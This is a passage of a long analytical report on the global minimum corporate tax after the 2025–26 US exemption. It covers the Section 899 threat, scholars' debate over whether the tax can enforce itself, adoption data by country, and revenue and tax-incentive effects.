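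The table also simplifies the backstop rule. Participating countries divide a given amount of tax, so if nine of the ten gave way, the tenth could in principle collect all $10 billion from groups operating there. The United States therefore needed almost every large market to give way, and an agreement with the whole G7 was much more useful to it than a series of bilateral deals.

### Why the other G7 members did not hold together

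Among the other six G7 members, Britain, France, Germany and Italy had enacted the backstop rule, but Japan was not due to adopt it until 2026 and Canada had only published a draft. A united refusal would have required the Japanese and Canadian governments to risk retaliation for a rule they were not yet using.

The costs of refusing also fell on companies that knew what they stood to lose, while the benefits of the backstop rule were spread across many treasuries. The UK government said that British businesses had raised significant concerns about Section 899 with Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, in the weeks before the deal. Wells (2025) reported in *Lloyd's commends removal of Section 899 from US reconciliation bill* that the chair of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, praised the removal of Section 899 as a great help to British companies with American interests.

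On 24 June a senior British Treasury official, Tim Power, was still warning in public that the American system could let US companies make large profits in low-tax countries, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Fears for Business Competitiveness Amid US Global Tax Demands* (2025). Four days later Britain joined the G7 statement that accepted the exemption. The differences between the two tax systems remained, so the American threat is a more likely explanation for the reversal than a change of mind about the merits.

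The German government was divided. According to City AM's *Can a global minimum tax survive Trump?*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said after the deal that the minimum tax "no longer has a future", while the finance minister, from the other party in the governing coalition, insisted that Germany was still committed to it. Merz complained that European companies would now be at a disadvantage. That concern can also weaken an international coalition, because once American companies have an exemption, governments that want to protect their own companies have a reason to relax the tax for everyone.

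### Critics from developing countries

The rest of the Inclusive Framework had to respond to a bargain that seven rich countries had already made. Saint-Amans thought this made the OECD talks less inclusive and put the G7 ahead of the G20, which had endorsed the original tax.

The Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation, a group of economists and former officials chaired by Joseph Stiglitz and Jayati Ghosh, wanted other countries to reject the exemption. Its paper *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform* reports that 28 countries, including China and four of the G7 members that had agreed to pursue the American proposal, expressed serious concerns about it.

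The commission understands why small and poor countries might give in and hope that the American measures are temporary. It thinks they would be among the main losers, because a small country has little bargaining power outside a multilateral system. It also expects concessions to encourage more threats, and points to a later American threat of trade sanctions against countries that voted for a carbon agreement on shipping. That threat fits its argument, but an administration that uses tariffs so readily might have made it even if the G7 had refused to make concessions.

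The commission's reasoning about the strength of the American position is similar to that in the illustration. It argues that a country whose companies depend on foreign partners cannot punish those partners without hurting itself, so an agreement can hold even if not every country joins. It calls this "Multilateralism Minus One".

Developing countries avoided one outcome that the commission feared. An earlier American proposal would have counted the tax that a US parent paid at home as if its foreign subsidiaries had paid it, leaving less tax for the countries where those subsidiaries operated. The final package rules this out for the domestic top-up tax. But Saint-Amans warns that the new room for tax incentives may hurt developing countries. Many cannot afford to pay companies refundable credits, and may now come under pressure again to give tax breaks that the minimum tax had made pointless.

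### Whether the threat was a bluff

The United States never imposed the retaliatory tax, and some of the tax's supporters said they did not want it imposed. Smith told a conference that "hopefully it'll never take effect", and the administration made much the same case to Republican senators, some of whom had reservations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Even the Cato Institute, which wanted the minimum tax to fail, opposed retaliation as an unnecessary risk to the American economy.

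Investors did not trade as if they expected the tax to become law. Prices moved little when Congress dropped it, and a TD Securities strategist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills ‘Revenge Tax’ That Spooked Wall Street* (2025) said it was hard to know whether the market had seriously expected it to pass. Ma (2025), in *The ‘revenge tax’ buried deep in the budget bill*, reported a warning from George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank that the tax could turn a trade war into a "capital war". But such warnings concern the damage the tax would do if it passed, and are little evidence of how likely it was to pass.

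Some of the people who would have paid the tax took the threat more seriously. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2025), a manager at a large American bond fund said that foreign clients were "panicked" and assumed the tax would apply to their US government bonds, although the text was ambiguous. US Treasury officials told senators that Section 899 was already forcing countries to negotiate, but this is weak evidence because the officials were then trying to keep it in the bill. The British government's account is more useful because Britain gave way, although its ministers had made an unpopular concession and so had reason to stress what they had avoided.

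A threat can work even when markets stay calm. In the illustration, a country gives way at a 26 percent chance of retaliation, yet an investor who thought the tax had a 26 percent chance of passing would have been right to bet against it. The House had already passed the tax, and the Senate committee had softened it but kept it, so a government had good reason to put the chance of some version becoming law well above zero.

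The threat seems to have lost force once the tax was out of the bill. Smith repeated it in September and again in early December, when he told negotiators they "must reach agreement". They missed the American year-end deadline. On 2 January 2026 Ron Estes, the main House sponsor of the tax, responded that Congress would "continue to trust, but verify", according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lawmaker ‘Confident’ Reshaped Global Tax Deal Is Imminent* (2026). The other governments had made their main concession in June, about a week before the tax bill became law.

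## The view that the agreement was unsound before the United States left

By the time the House passed Section 899 in May 2025, critics had been arguing for more than three years that the minimum tax would not last. Some thought countries with many multinationals lost money by adopting it. Others thought foreign governments had no right to the tax, and that the American officials who agreed to it could not commit Congress. If these critics were right, the agreement was already weak when American threats brought it down.

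### Mason's fail-safe argument

Supporters of the tax had expected it to enforce itself, because under its rules, if one country does not tax a profit, another automatically does. Ruth Mason, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls these rules "fiscal fail-safes" in *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery* (2022).

She traces the idea to earlier OECD rules on hybrid instruments, which companies used to deduct interest in one country without declaring it as income in another. Under those rules, the paying country should refuse the deduction, and if it doesn't, the receiving country taxes the payment. Either country can close the loophole alone, so one government could not keep it open by itself.

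The minimum tax extends this to low-taxed profit in general. Like Devereux, Mason concludes that a low-tax country may as well collect the money itself. She gives the example of Switzerland, which proposed amending its constitution to do so. She expected Congress to come under the same pressure, because once enough other countries had the backstop rule, they would collect minimum tax from American groups until Congress adopted the tax and directed the money to the US Treasury.

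Mason admitted that nobody knew how many countries this required. She worried most about the EU's unanimity rule, which let Hungary or Poland stop the whole bloc from adopting the tax, although neither was large enough to resist it alone. The EU overcame that obstacle three months later.

### Cui's example

Wei Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, argues that this reasoning assumes, without explaining why, that a first large group of countries would adopt the tax. Cui, who teaches law at the University of British Columbia, assumes that governments try to maximise national income, which includes both tax revenue and the profits of the country's own multinationals. A country therefore loses money when a foreign government taxes its companies, but not when its own government does.

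The example follows a multinational group, M, through five countries:

- U is M's home country, such as the United States or Germany.
- Z is a low-tax country where M has a subsidiary, such as Ireland or Singapore.
- X and Y are higher-tax countries where M also operates, such as France.
- H is home to a holding company that sits between M's parent and the subsidiary in Z. Luxembourg is a typical case.

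Suppose M earns 100 in Z and pays no tax there. This example leaves out the substance carve-out and the backstop rule for now.

| Step | Tax to U | Tax to Z | Left for M | U's national income from this profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the minimum tax | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| U adopts the parent-country rule | 15 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| Z responds with a domestic top-up tax | 0 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
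| U repeals its rule | 0 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
| Z repeals its tax to keep M | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

U's rule does U no harm until Z responds with its own tax. Z has every reason to do so, because M pays 15 either way and Z has first claim on the money. U then collects nothing, so it can repeal its rule without losing revenue. Once it does, M can save tax by moving to a low-tax country without a top-up, so Z has to drop its own tax to keep the business, and both countries are back where they started.

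H could apply the parent-country rule in U's place, but Cui doubts that it would, because groups put holding companies in countries like H largely to avoid tax on foreign profits and can easily move those companies.

Cui applies this reasoning to Germany, using estimates by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier. If low-tax countries did not react, a German parent-country rule would raise between €5.1 and €6.7 billion a year from German groups' existing low-taxed profits. If those countries all collect the tax first, they get that money, and Germany gains only the €1.7 to €1.9 billion from German groups shifting less profit abroad. By Cui's accounting, Germany gives up several billion euros of national income to raise a smaller sum from its own companies.

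That comparison probably makes the tax look worse for Germany than it is. It leaves out foreign groups that shift profit out of Germany. If they shift less, Germany collects more tax on foreign-owned profit, which raises national income by Cui's definition. German multinationals also have foreign shareholders, so some of the profit that Singapore or Ireland taxes would not have been German income anyway.

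Clausing and others argue that the larger benefit is indirect, because a minimum tax limits tax competition and so lets countries raise their own rates. Cui replies that this benefit would have to be worth tens of billions a year to a country like the United States, and that no scholar has shown this. The 15 percent minimum is also well below the rate in many home countries, so companies still gain by shifting profit.

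### Whether the backstop rule changes the result

Now suppose X and Y adopt the backstop rule. If U and Z do nothing, X and Y collect the 15 in tax and U's national income falls to 85. Mason would expect U to adopt the parent-country rule and get the 15 back. Cui points out that Z would then adopt a domestic top-up tax and collect the 15 first, leaving U's income at 85 again.

Cui is right about this, and it follows from Mason's own account of who collects the tax first. But the backstop also removes U's financial reason to stay out. Since U neither gains nor loses money by joining, a modest political preference could decide whether it joins.

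Cui also argues that the backstop gives Z little reason to act. Suppose M will invest only where it earns at least 10 percent, and X and Z each offer a project costing $100. Z adds a tax break worth $1. X has the backstop rule and charges M's local business $1 to cancel the tax break.

| Return in Z before the tax break | Return in X before the backstop | What M does | Should Z withdraw the tax break? |
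|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12% | Stays out of Z, because X cancels the benefit | No, since M stays out either way |
| 9% | 10% | Invests in Z and leaves X | No, since the tax break works |
| 10% | 12% | Invests in both | Yes, and Z keeps $1 |

The backstop seems to work only in the last row. But in that case, Cui says, M would have invested in Z without any tax break, so Z should have withdrawn the tax break long before X acted.

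This overlooks competition between low-tax countries. Suppose another country, W, offers M the same project and $1 tax break as Z. Without the backstop, Z has to keep its tax break or lose M. With the backstop, X cancels the benefit in W as well, so Z can withdraw its tax break without giving M a reason to move. Tax havens are in roughly this position, because a group can book its patent income in any of them. The result still depends on M being unwilling to leave X, which is realistic for large markets, as Devereux's figure for Britain suggests.

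Cui allows one exception that matters for the American case. The backstop does give U a reason to act when M earns low-taxed profit in U, its home country. If U has no domestic top-up tax, X takes money that would otherwise have stayed in U, whereas a domestic top-up tax would send that money from M to U's own government. Cui notes that U might instead retaliate or go to court, and cites the threats that Republicans in Congress had already made.

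This also helps explain why Republicans fought so hard against the backstop, even though Cui calls its enforcement power illusory. The backstop could take money from American groups without giving the United States a good reason to adopt the parent-country rule.

### Where Cui and Mason disagree

Cui agrees with Mason that a low-tax country should collect the tax itself if the home countries of multinationals are going to tax the profit anyway. They disagree about those home countries. Mason assumes that a few high-tax countries, home to most large multinationals, want to limit tax competition even if this restricts their own use of tax incentives. The rest of her argument follows once these countries act together. She calls their wish to limit tax competition a "current desire", and Cui questions how long it will last.

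They also measure a country's interest differently. Mason asks whether a government would leave tax revenue for others to collect, while Cui asks whether the country as a whole would be richer. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version of *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, Cui describes the tax as "incentive incompatible", meaning that self-interested governments would not maintain it. A German finance minister gains €1.7 billion or more by Mason's measure, but Germany loses by Cui's. Governments care about both revenue and national wealth, and finance ministries probably give more weight to revenue.

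Mason's argument also gives a country two choices, to adopt the tax or to let others collect it. The United States took a third course and deterred others from collecting it. Collection by other countries works as a fail-safe against a small tax haven, but it works much less well against a country that can punish them for it.

### The objection to taxing American profits abroad

Republicans in Congress objected on grounds of sovereignty. They argued that if Congress grants an American company a research credit for work done in Ohio, France has no right to tax the company's French subsidiary on the basis that the company's American tax bill is too low. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Ways and Means Republicans Introduce Bill to Combat Biden's Global Tax Surrender* (2023), Jason Smith said the deal penalised American tax policies while favouring Chinese state subsidies, and claimed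 it would let other countries take more than $120 billion of US tax revenue over a decade. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation was less certain. According to Cui, it found that the United States could gain or lose revenue if other countries adopted the tax and it did not, depending on where companies moved their profits.

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute argues against tax harmonisation in general. He thinks governments should compete for investment and design tax rules to suit their own economies, coordinating through domestic law and bilateral treaties. He considers extraterritorial tax rules "inherently unstable" and sees even the 2026 exemption as only a first step away from them. To show that discontent extends beyond the United States, he cites concerns about the tax voiced by Estonia and more than ten other EU members.

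Mason concedes part of this, writing that small and developing countries use low taxes to make up for what they lack in workforce and manufacturing capacity. But Cui cites recent research that finds little evidence that foreign investment responds to tax rates at the margin. If that is right, tax competition does less damage than supporters of the minimum tax believe and less good than Michel believes.

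Cui distinguishes two readings of the backstop, which differ on whether it is extraterritorial. On the first, which follows the text of the model rules, France charges only the French subsidiary, which it could always have taxed more heavily. On the second, which many commentators use, France is in effect taxing profit in Ohio. Cui finds the second reading alarming, because every country where a group operates could then claim the same profit. The first also troubles Cui. It allows one country to penalise another for its corporate tax policy, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning would not cover wealth taxes or fossil fuel subsidies.

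Defenders of the backstop reply that it is a small step from what governments, including the United States, have long done, which is to tax their own companies on the profits of foreign subsidiaries. The usual justification for those older taxes is that the parent owns the profit, as an American company owns the profit of its Irish subsidiary. That justification does not extend to the backstop, because a French subsidiary owns no part of what its American parent earns. This distinction strengthens the objection to the backstop but weakens Michel's general claim, since taxes of the older kind have lasted for decades.

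The American position also changed with the party in power. Cui notes that the Biden administration proposed a forerunner of the backstop in 2021. In July 2023 a Treasury official told Congress that the United States supported the backstop mainly because it would punish China for failing to adopt the parent-country rule.

### The 2023 retaliation bill

Republicans announced early what they would do. In May 2023, every Republican on the Ways and Means Committee sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defending American Jobs and Investment Act* (2023). Its proposed section 899, much like the 2025 version, would have raised taxes year by year on investors from countries with extraterritorial or discriminatory taxes. It would also have let the President bar them from federal contracts.

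The bill defined an extraterritorial tax in a way that covered the backstop rule. The definition excluded any tax that a company owes because it owns the business that earned the profit, so it did not cover the parent-country rule. The bill's separate category of discriminatory taxes was loosely worded and might have covered more. The exemption that the United States won in 2026 covers both rules, so its negotiators obtained more than the central complaint of 2023 required.

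The House Ways and Means Committee promised that the retaliatory tax would not apply if other countries left American businesses alone, and noted approvingly that several had already omitted the backstop. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal editorial, included in the committee's *WSJ* (2023), predicted that the opposition would continue into any Republican administration that took office in 2025. European governments therefore had public notice about eighteen months before the November 2024 American election.

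Not all opponents wanted retaliation. In *House GOP Pushes Back Against OECD*, Michel argued that Congress should stop funding the OECD and make the United States more attractive to investors instead of raising taxes on foreigners.

### An agreement that Congress had not approved

The Treasury negotiated the 2021 deal, but only Congress could write the tax into American law. Mason (2021), in *The Fine Print on the Global Tax Deal*, warned a month after the deal that international agreements do not by themselves produce domestic approval. She explained that the administration had hoped the deal would help win over Congress. If the rest of the world accepted a minimum rate, members would have less reason to fear that higher American taxes would drive companies abroad. Democrats in Congress had already cut back Biden's proposed tax increases, citing competition with other countries.

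In January 2022 Republicans led by Representative Kevin Hern objected to the administration's "unilateral effort", according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Biden Administration Has Made Tax Promises to the World Without Congressional Approval* (2022). In his *Letter to Hon. Janet Yellen, Secretary of the Treasury*, Hern called it "a fool's errand" to negotiate without substantive input from both parties on the tax committees.

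The attempt to legislate failed later that year. According to the accounting firm Deloitte, Republicans opposed it, as did at least one Democratic senator who thought it premature. In a December 2022 letter, Republicans told Yellen that she had made commitments the administration "has no authority to fulfill" and asked her to stop encouraging other countries to use the backstop against American companies (Senate Finance Committee, 2022). The EU adopted its directive the same week.

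The constitutional objection is strong against any claim that the United States had promised to adopt the tax, but weaker against the other part of the deal, in which members accepted that others could apply the rules. Congress does not have to act for France to tax a French subsidiary or for an American administration to refrain from retaliating. Biden's Treasury could commit to not retaliating and keep that commitment while he was in office, but it could not bind the next president or stop a later Congress from passing a retaliatory tax.

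Other governments went ahead knowing this. They were relying on the backstop as a way to persuade Congress, which American negotiators had failed to do. The backstop had some effect. Bonjorn, in a legal article published by Stetson University, agrees that the tax threatens American sovereignty but thinks ignoring it would be worse than adapting US law to it. Michel describes Congress's 2025 changes to the US minimum tax as implicit concessions to the OECD.

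### How well Cui's theory fits what happened

Cui's theory helps explain why the other G7 members gave up the backstop so easily. A country that expects little from a rule will abandon it under a weaker threat. In the earlier illustration, a country with half as much revenue at stake gives way at half the chance of retaliation. The theory does not explain the timing, because Britain's incentives under the tax did not change in the days before it accepted the exemption.

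Some of the evidence on who gained also supports Cui. A 2023 analysis in Tax Notes found that investment hubs were the winners from the deal, although critics had expected it to favour the large countries where multinationals are based. Other countries also wanted the exemption for their own companies. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit in Évian, reports that China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected during negotiations over the exemption's terms that they were not eligible.

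The main difficulty for this view is that countries have adopted the tax. Cui noted in early 2024 that the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were all staying out, but Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have since passed laws adopting parts of it. *G7 France* reports that every G7 country except the United States has now implemented all three rules. Most of these countries have large multinationals, and under the theory, such countries should lose the most.

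Cui anticipates the objection and offers several replies. Low-tax countries might adopt a domestic top-up tax early to discourage home countries from adopting the parent-country rule, or to find out which other incentives the OECD would still allow. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and Canada might be cooperating for a common goal, making a mistake, or following the preferences of particular politicians and officials. By allowing that these large economies might be cooperating, Cui concedes a good deal to Mason, whose argument starts from their wish to do so. Cui also gives no date by which the tax should have unravelled, so continued adoption can always count as temporary.

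Low-tax countries may have a simpler reason to keep the tax. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) reports that Bahrain, Bulgaria, Hungary, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates joined while keeping their ordinary corporate rates below 15 percent. They collect more from the largest groups and still offer low rates to other firms, so they lose much less by keeping the tax than they would by raising rates for all firms.

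The exemption also seems unlikely to draw many headquarters to the United States. Kern (2025), in *Does the US Exception Threaten Pillar Two*, expected Pillar Two to survive the exemption, partly because the gap between the American and international minimum taxes was modest. Cui found little evidence that multinationals move their global headquarters for tax reasons.

But the exemption has put American groups that can blend their profits in much the same position as M after U repeals its rule. If Cui is right, the low-tax countries that depend most on these groups should be the first to repeal their domestic top-up taxes.

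## Whether the minimum tax still binds American firms and keeps other countries in

The three views lead to different predictions. If the agreement survived, low-tax countries should keep their domestic top-up taxes, more countries should adopt them, and few besides the United States should win an exemption. If American threats decided the outcome, exemptions should spread, because other governments have seen that pressure works. If the agreement was unsound from the start, countries should begin to repeal the tax.

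Eleven months after the exemption, no country is known to have repealed the tax. A few more have adopted it, and Brazil has approached the OECD about an exemption of its own. American firms still face a tax of about 15 percent in most of the low-tax countries where they book profits, though not in the Cayman Islands or Puerto Rico. But nearly all the evidence on profits and revenue dates from before the exemption, so it is too early to say that any of the three views is right.

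### Why the adoption counts differ

Published counts of adopting countries range from 46 to more than 60, mostly because they define adoption differently. Saint-Amans counts 46 domestic top-up taxes in January 2026. Clausing counts 49 countries with either a domestic top-up tax or a parent-country rule, and Kenney counts 62 jurisdictions where the minimum tax was in effect in some form.

The fullest count comes from Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*. They combined the trackers that large accounting firms publish and found information on 218 tax systems:

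| Rules in effect | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Parent-country rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Backstop rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

By this count, 63 jurisdictions have at least one of the three rules, including Oman, which has only a parent-country rule. The total leaves out Bermuda, whose 15 percent tax on large multinationals is formally an ordinary corporate tax. Adding Bermuda and Saudi Arabia, which has announced a domestic top-up tax for 2027, would bring the total to 65.

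The gap between Saint-Amans's count of 46 domestic top-up taxes and Koch and colleagues' count of 62 is harder to explain. One likely reason is that Koch and colleagues include taxes, such as Nigeria's and Zimbabwe's, that the OECD may not have recognised as meeting its standard. Their list also has some errors. For example, it shows Canada with a backstop rule since 2025, but the Canadian government introduced its bill for one only in May 2026. All of these totals could be off by a few.

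The study also found 155 jurisdictions with none of the rules, including more than half of the Inclusive Framework's members. More than half of the domestic top-up taxes are in Europe, and the study warns that the minimum tax could become a mainly European project. Counting countries understates the tax's reach, because many of those without the rules host few multinationals. Clausing cites an estimate that 90 percent of large multinationals were in scope by the end of 2025, though this included American groups that the backstop rule would have covered without the exemption.

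### Changes since the American withdrawal

The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026), a private website that logs new tax laws by date, has no repeal among its entries from mid-December 2025 to 26 November 2026. The table combines its entries with the data from Koch and colleagues:

| Change | Where |
|---|---|
| Repealed the minimum tax | Nowhere |
| Began charging a domestic top-up tax in 2026 | Cape Verde, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Montenegro, New Zealand, Nigeria, South Korea |
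| Announced or drafted one | Saudi Arabia (from 2027), Monaco (draft law) |
| Dropped one from its plans | Curaçao |
| Delayed the parent-country and backstop rules under an EU option | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia |
| Offered or proposed relief for companies with older tax guarantees | Uruguay, Vietnam |
| Sought recognition for its own system | Brazil |

The jump from 35 to 54 domestic top-up taxes in 2025 is weak evidence of how governments reacted to Trump, because some had already passed the laws. Brazil, for example, passed its law in 2024. Decisions after the G7 statement of June 2025 are better evidence. South Korea and Israel passed their domestic taxes that December, Montenegro published its law in March 2026, and Saudi Arabia made its announcement in November. All four went ahead knowing that American groups would escape the other two rules. But none of them is among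 the 20 countries where American groups book the most profit, so they had less at stake than Ireland or Singapore.

Curaçao has come closest to retreating from the minimum tax. Its 2024 draft included a domestic top-up tax, but the law it published in October 2026 contains only the parent-country rule. The choice is unexpected, since a low-tax country normally gains more from the domestic tax.

Uruguay has kept its top-up tax but softened it for companies with agreements that protect them from tax increases. The government first planned to waive the tax for these companies, then decided in August 2026 that they must pay it but may apply for compensation. An applicant has to show that it cannot fully credit the tax abroad. A country can therefore keep a minimum tax while giving some of the money back, which a count of repeals would not show.

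Koch and colleagues also tested what makes a country adopt a domestic top-up tax. For each of 104 countries, they measured the share of its ten largest sources of foreign investment that had a parent-country rule. Countries where that share was 10 percentage points higher were about 8 points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. This supports the argument, which Devereux, Mason and Cui all make, that low-tax countries collect the tax when another country would otherwise collect it.

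The study found no similar effect for the backstop rule, but this is weak evidence that the agreement can do without it. The estimate is imprecise, and every country with the backstop rule also has the parent-country rule, so the two effects are hard to separate. The data also come from a period when the backstop rule was new or not yet in force.

### EU members

EU law requires member states to adopt the minimum tax, but those with fewer than twelve groups headquartered there may put off the parent-country and backstop rules for six years. Five have done so, although Slovakia charges a domestic top-up tax in the meantime. Malta has no top-up tax of any kind. Its corporate rate is 35 percent, but it refunds up to six-sevenths of the tax to shareholders, which can cut the real rate to 5 percent. In September 2025 it began letting companies choose a final tax of 15 percent with no refund, so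 that a group that would owe a top-up elsewhere can pay Malta instead.

The other members have spent 2026 writing the American exemption into their laws. The lower houses of the German and Dutch parliaments approved their versions on 12 November, and Sweden's parliament passed its version on 25 November. Ireland, Luxembourg and Austria had bills under way.

France is the exception so far. On 28 October its National Assembly rejected the government's amendment introducing the exemption, so French law still applied the backstop rule to American groups at that point. The government has time to try again, because groups usually have 15 months after the end of a financial year to file, which for 2026 means until March 2028. The vote shows that a national parliament can hold up a concession its government has made abroad. If France never passes the exemption, that will also test whether the US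 government is still willing to retaliate against a single country.

### China, India and Brazil

China has adopted none of the rules, and its companies have no exemption from other countries' top-up taxes, but they seem to pay very little. Koch and colleagues looked at the accounts of five of the largest Chinese multinationals. The carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million for top-up tax in 2024, or 0.02 percent of its profit. Tencent, Alibaba and the bank ICBC expected no material effect, and the electronics maker Xiaomi reported no effective rate below 15 percent in any country that had adopted the rules. These are the companies' own statements about the first years of the tax, but they suggest China has little reason yet to fight for an exemption.

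In late 2025 India was setting up a panel to draft rules, according to BDO's *Corporate Tax News*, but Koch and colleagues found no legislation by mid-2026. Staying out costs India's companies little, because the main countries where they invest already have a corporate rate above 15 percent or a domestic top-up tax.

Brazil has charged a domestic top-up tax since 2025 and has kept refining it. It has also approached the OECD about having its system recognised alongside the American one, according to a trade-press report that Koch and colleagues cite. If the system were recognised, foreign groups in Brazil, including American ones, would still pay the top-up tax. An exemption like this would do limited damage, but each new exemption leaves fewer groups under the parent-country and backstop rules, which weakens low-tax countries' incentive to charge the domestic tax.

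### Where American groups book their profits

In 2023, American multinationals booked more than 40 percent of their foreign earnings in eight low-tax jurisdictions, according to the US government data that Clausing uses. By 2026, six of the eight had a 15 percent tax of some kind for large groups:

| Jurisdiction | Tax on large American groups |
|---|---|
| Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland | Domestic top-up tax since 2024 |
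| Singapore | Domestic top-up tax since 2025 |
| Bermuda | 15 percent corporate tax since 2025 |
| Cayman Islands, Puerto Rico | No minimum tax |

The best evidence that the minimum tax still binds American firms is that Ireland and Singapore were the two largest foreign locations for American profits in 2023.

The most obvious gap is the Cayman Islands, which have no corporate tax or top-up tax and received about 6 percent of American direct investment abroad between 2020 and 2024. Under the exemption, only the United States can tax an American group's profits there, and it may collect nothing on them because it averages the group's foreign taxes across countries.

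Clausing also uses American tax returns to show how much profit American groups book in low-tax countries. Among the 20 countries where they booked the most profit in 2023, the low-tax ones had $423 billion, taxed at an average of 8.6 percent, while the others had $277 billion, taxed at an average of 25.4 percent. The low-tax countries had about 2 percent as many people as the others.

These figures end in 2023, the latest year available when Clausing wrote in June 2026, so they don't cover the period since the minimum tax began in 2024, let alone since the exemption. Clausing sees signs that profit shifting had already eased in 2022 and 2023, and thinks companies were preparing for the tax. That is plausible but, as she says, hard to separate from other causes.

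Irish statistics that Clausing cites show that foreign multinationals, almost all of them American, were earning $300 billion in Ireland by 2025, equal to nearly half of the country's GDP. The top-up tax did not drive them out. But in 2025 a multinational had little to gain by moving profit from Ireland to the Cayman Islands, because other countries could still have taxed that profit under the backstop rule. From 2026 some American multinationals can save tax by making that move, so the Irish figures for 2026 and 2027 will be more informative.

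The other evidence comes from the tax disclosures that American accounting rules now require. Georges and Milin examined about 40 companies' disclosures for 2025 and found that the companies had cut their US tax by $11.5 billion through affiliates in tax havens. Ten drug and biotechnology companies accounted for more than half of this. Such savings are possible even if the minimum tax is working, because a company that pays 15 percent in a haven still pays less than the US corporate rate of 21 percent.

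### Revenue so far

Nobody yet has a good figure for how much the minimum tax raises. The first information returns, covering 2024, were generally due on 30 June 2026, but several governments postponed their deadlines. France moved both filing and payment to September, and Cyprus gave groups until the end of November.

Compliance may also be incomplete. Indonesia's tax authority identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to be in scope, but only a quarter had met their obligations by late October, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026). Some of the rest may owe no tax, but early revenue could be misleadingly low in countries where many taxpayers have yet to comply.

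The clearest reports of gains come from small low-tax jurisdictions. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect the windfalls that Speck discusses, and Ireland is gaining too. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were relocating because of the higher tax. This supports the view that the agreement survived, since a government that collects a windfall and keeps its companies has little reason to repeal the tax. But Parkinson was defending his own government's policy, and companies may still be deciding what to do. John Vella, an Oxford tax scholar, told the same newspaper that they would want to see how the rules work in practice.

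A tax haven's windfall also shows only who receives the money. The columnist Andrew Leahey, whom Speck quotes, suggests asking instead whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

No government or international body appears to have published a global estimate of the exemption's cost. The Dutch and British estimates, of 26 and 30 percent, are national. A rough calculation from Clausing's figures suggests that raising the tax on $423 billion of profits from 8.6 to 15 percent would bring in about $27 billion a year, before the substance carve-out. The exemption gives up only the revenue from profits in countries without a minimum tax of their own, such as the Cayman Islands, so its direct cost on these profits is probably well below $27 billion.

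That calculation leaves out profits that American groups earn at home, which the exemption also protects. Clausing cites an analysis of 342 large American companies that found an average effective tax rate of 14 percent between 2018 and 2022, and says that rates have fallen since. The minimum tax rules calculate the rate differently, but many of these companies would probably have owed something under the backstop rule. The calculation also assumes that companies leave their profits where they are. If low-tax countries start to repeal their taxes, the cost could be much larger.

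### The new allowance for tax incentives

A government can also weaken the minimum tax without repealing it. The January 2026 package lets countries give large companies certain tax breaks without triggering a top-up tax. Under the original rules, a credit payable in cash kept most of its value, but an ordinary credit, which can only reduce a tax bill, often triggered a top-up. The new allowance protects ordinary credits and deductions too, as long as they reward spending or production in the country.

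*How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* (Dom, 2026) describes the cap on this protection. A group can protect tax breaks worth up to 5.5 percent of its payroll in the country or 5.5 percent of the yearly depreciation on its tangible assets there, whichever is larger. It can instead choose a cap of 1 percent of the value of those assets.

Suppose two companies each make a profit of 1,000 in a country with a 15 percent tax, and the country offers as many qualifying tax breaks as the main cap allows:

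| | Patent company | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 10 | 2,000 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 500 |
| Largest protected tax break | 0.55 | 110 |
| Tax left to pay | 149.45 | 40 |
| Actual tax rate | 14.9% | 4% |

The patent company still pays almost the full 15 percent, but the factory can pay as little as 4 percent without owing a top-up tax, even before the older substance carve-out is applied. The allowance therefore gives little benefit to a group that books its patent income in a haven, and much more to countries that compete for factories and jobs, especially in industries with thin profit margins and large payrolls.

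Dom, a researcher at Bruegel, estimated how much room the cap gives each EU country. Relative to GDP, Luxembourg, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany have the most room on both the payroll and the asset measures, while Estonia, Croatia and Latvia have the least. Luxembourg's high ranking is surprising because it is better known for holding companies than for factories. Dom's data are from 2022 and overstate the assets that count, which may partly explain the asset ranking. The estimates show the most a country could give away under the cap, which may be far more than it chooses to give. They are still among the few figures available, because governments agreed to the allowance without publishing any assessment of its effects.

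Countries were already redesigning their incentives before the package. Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among those that introduced or reworked credits to fit the original rules. Bermuda passed credits to go with its new 15 percent tax, including one for employment and spending on the island that is aimed mainly at multinational insurers. In September and October 2026, Brazil adopted the new allowance and Singapore published a list of the tax breaks it considers eligible.

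Poorer countries may lose out in this competition, as Saint-Amans warned. They have tended to offer tax holidays, and a holiday that simply exempts profits does not qualify for the allowance, so it can still trigger a top-up tax.

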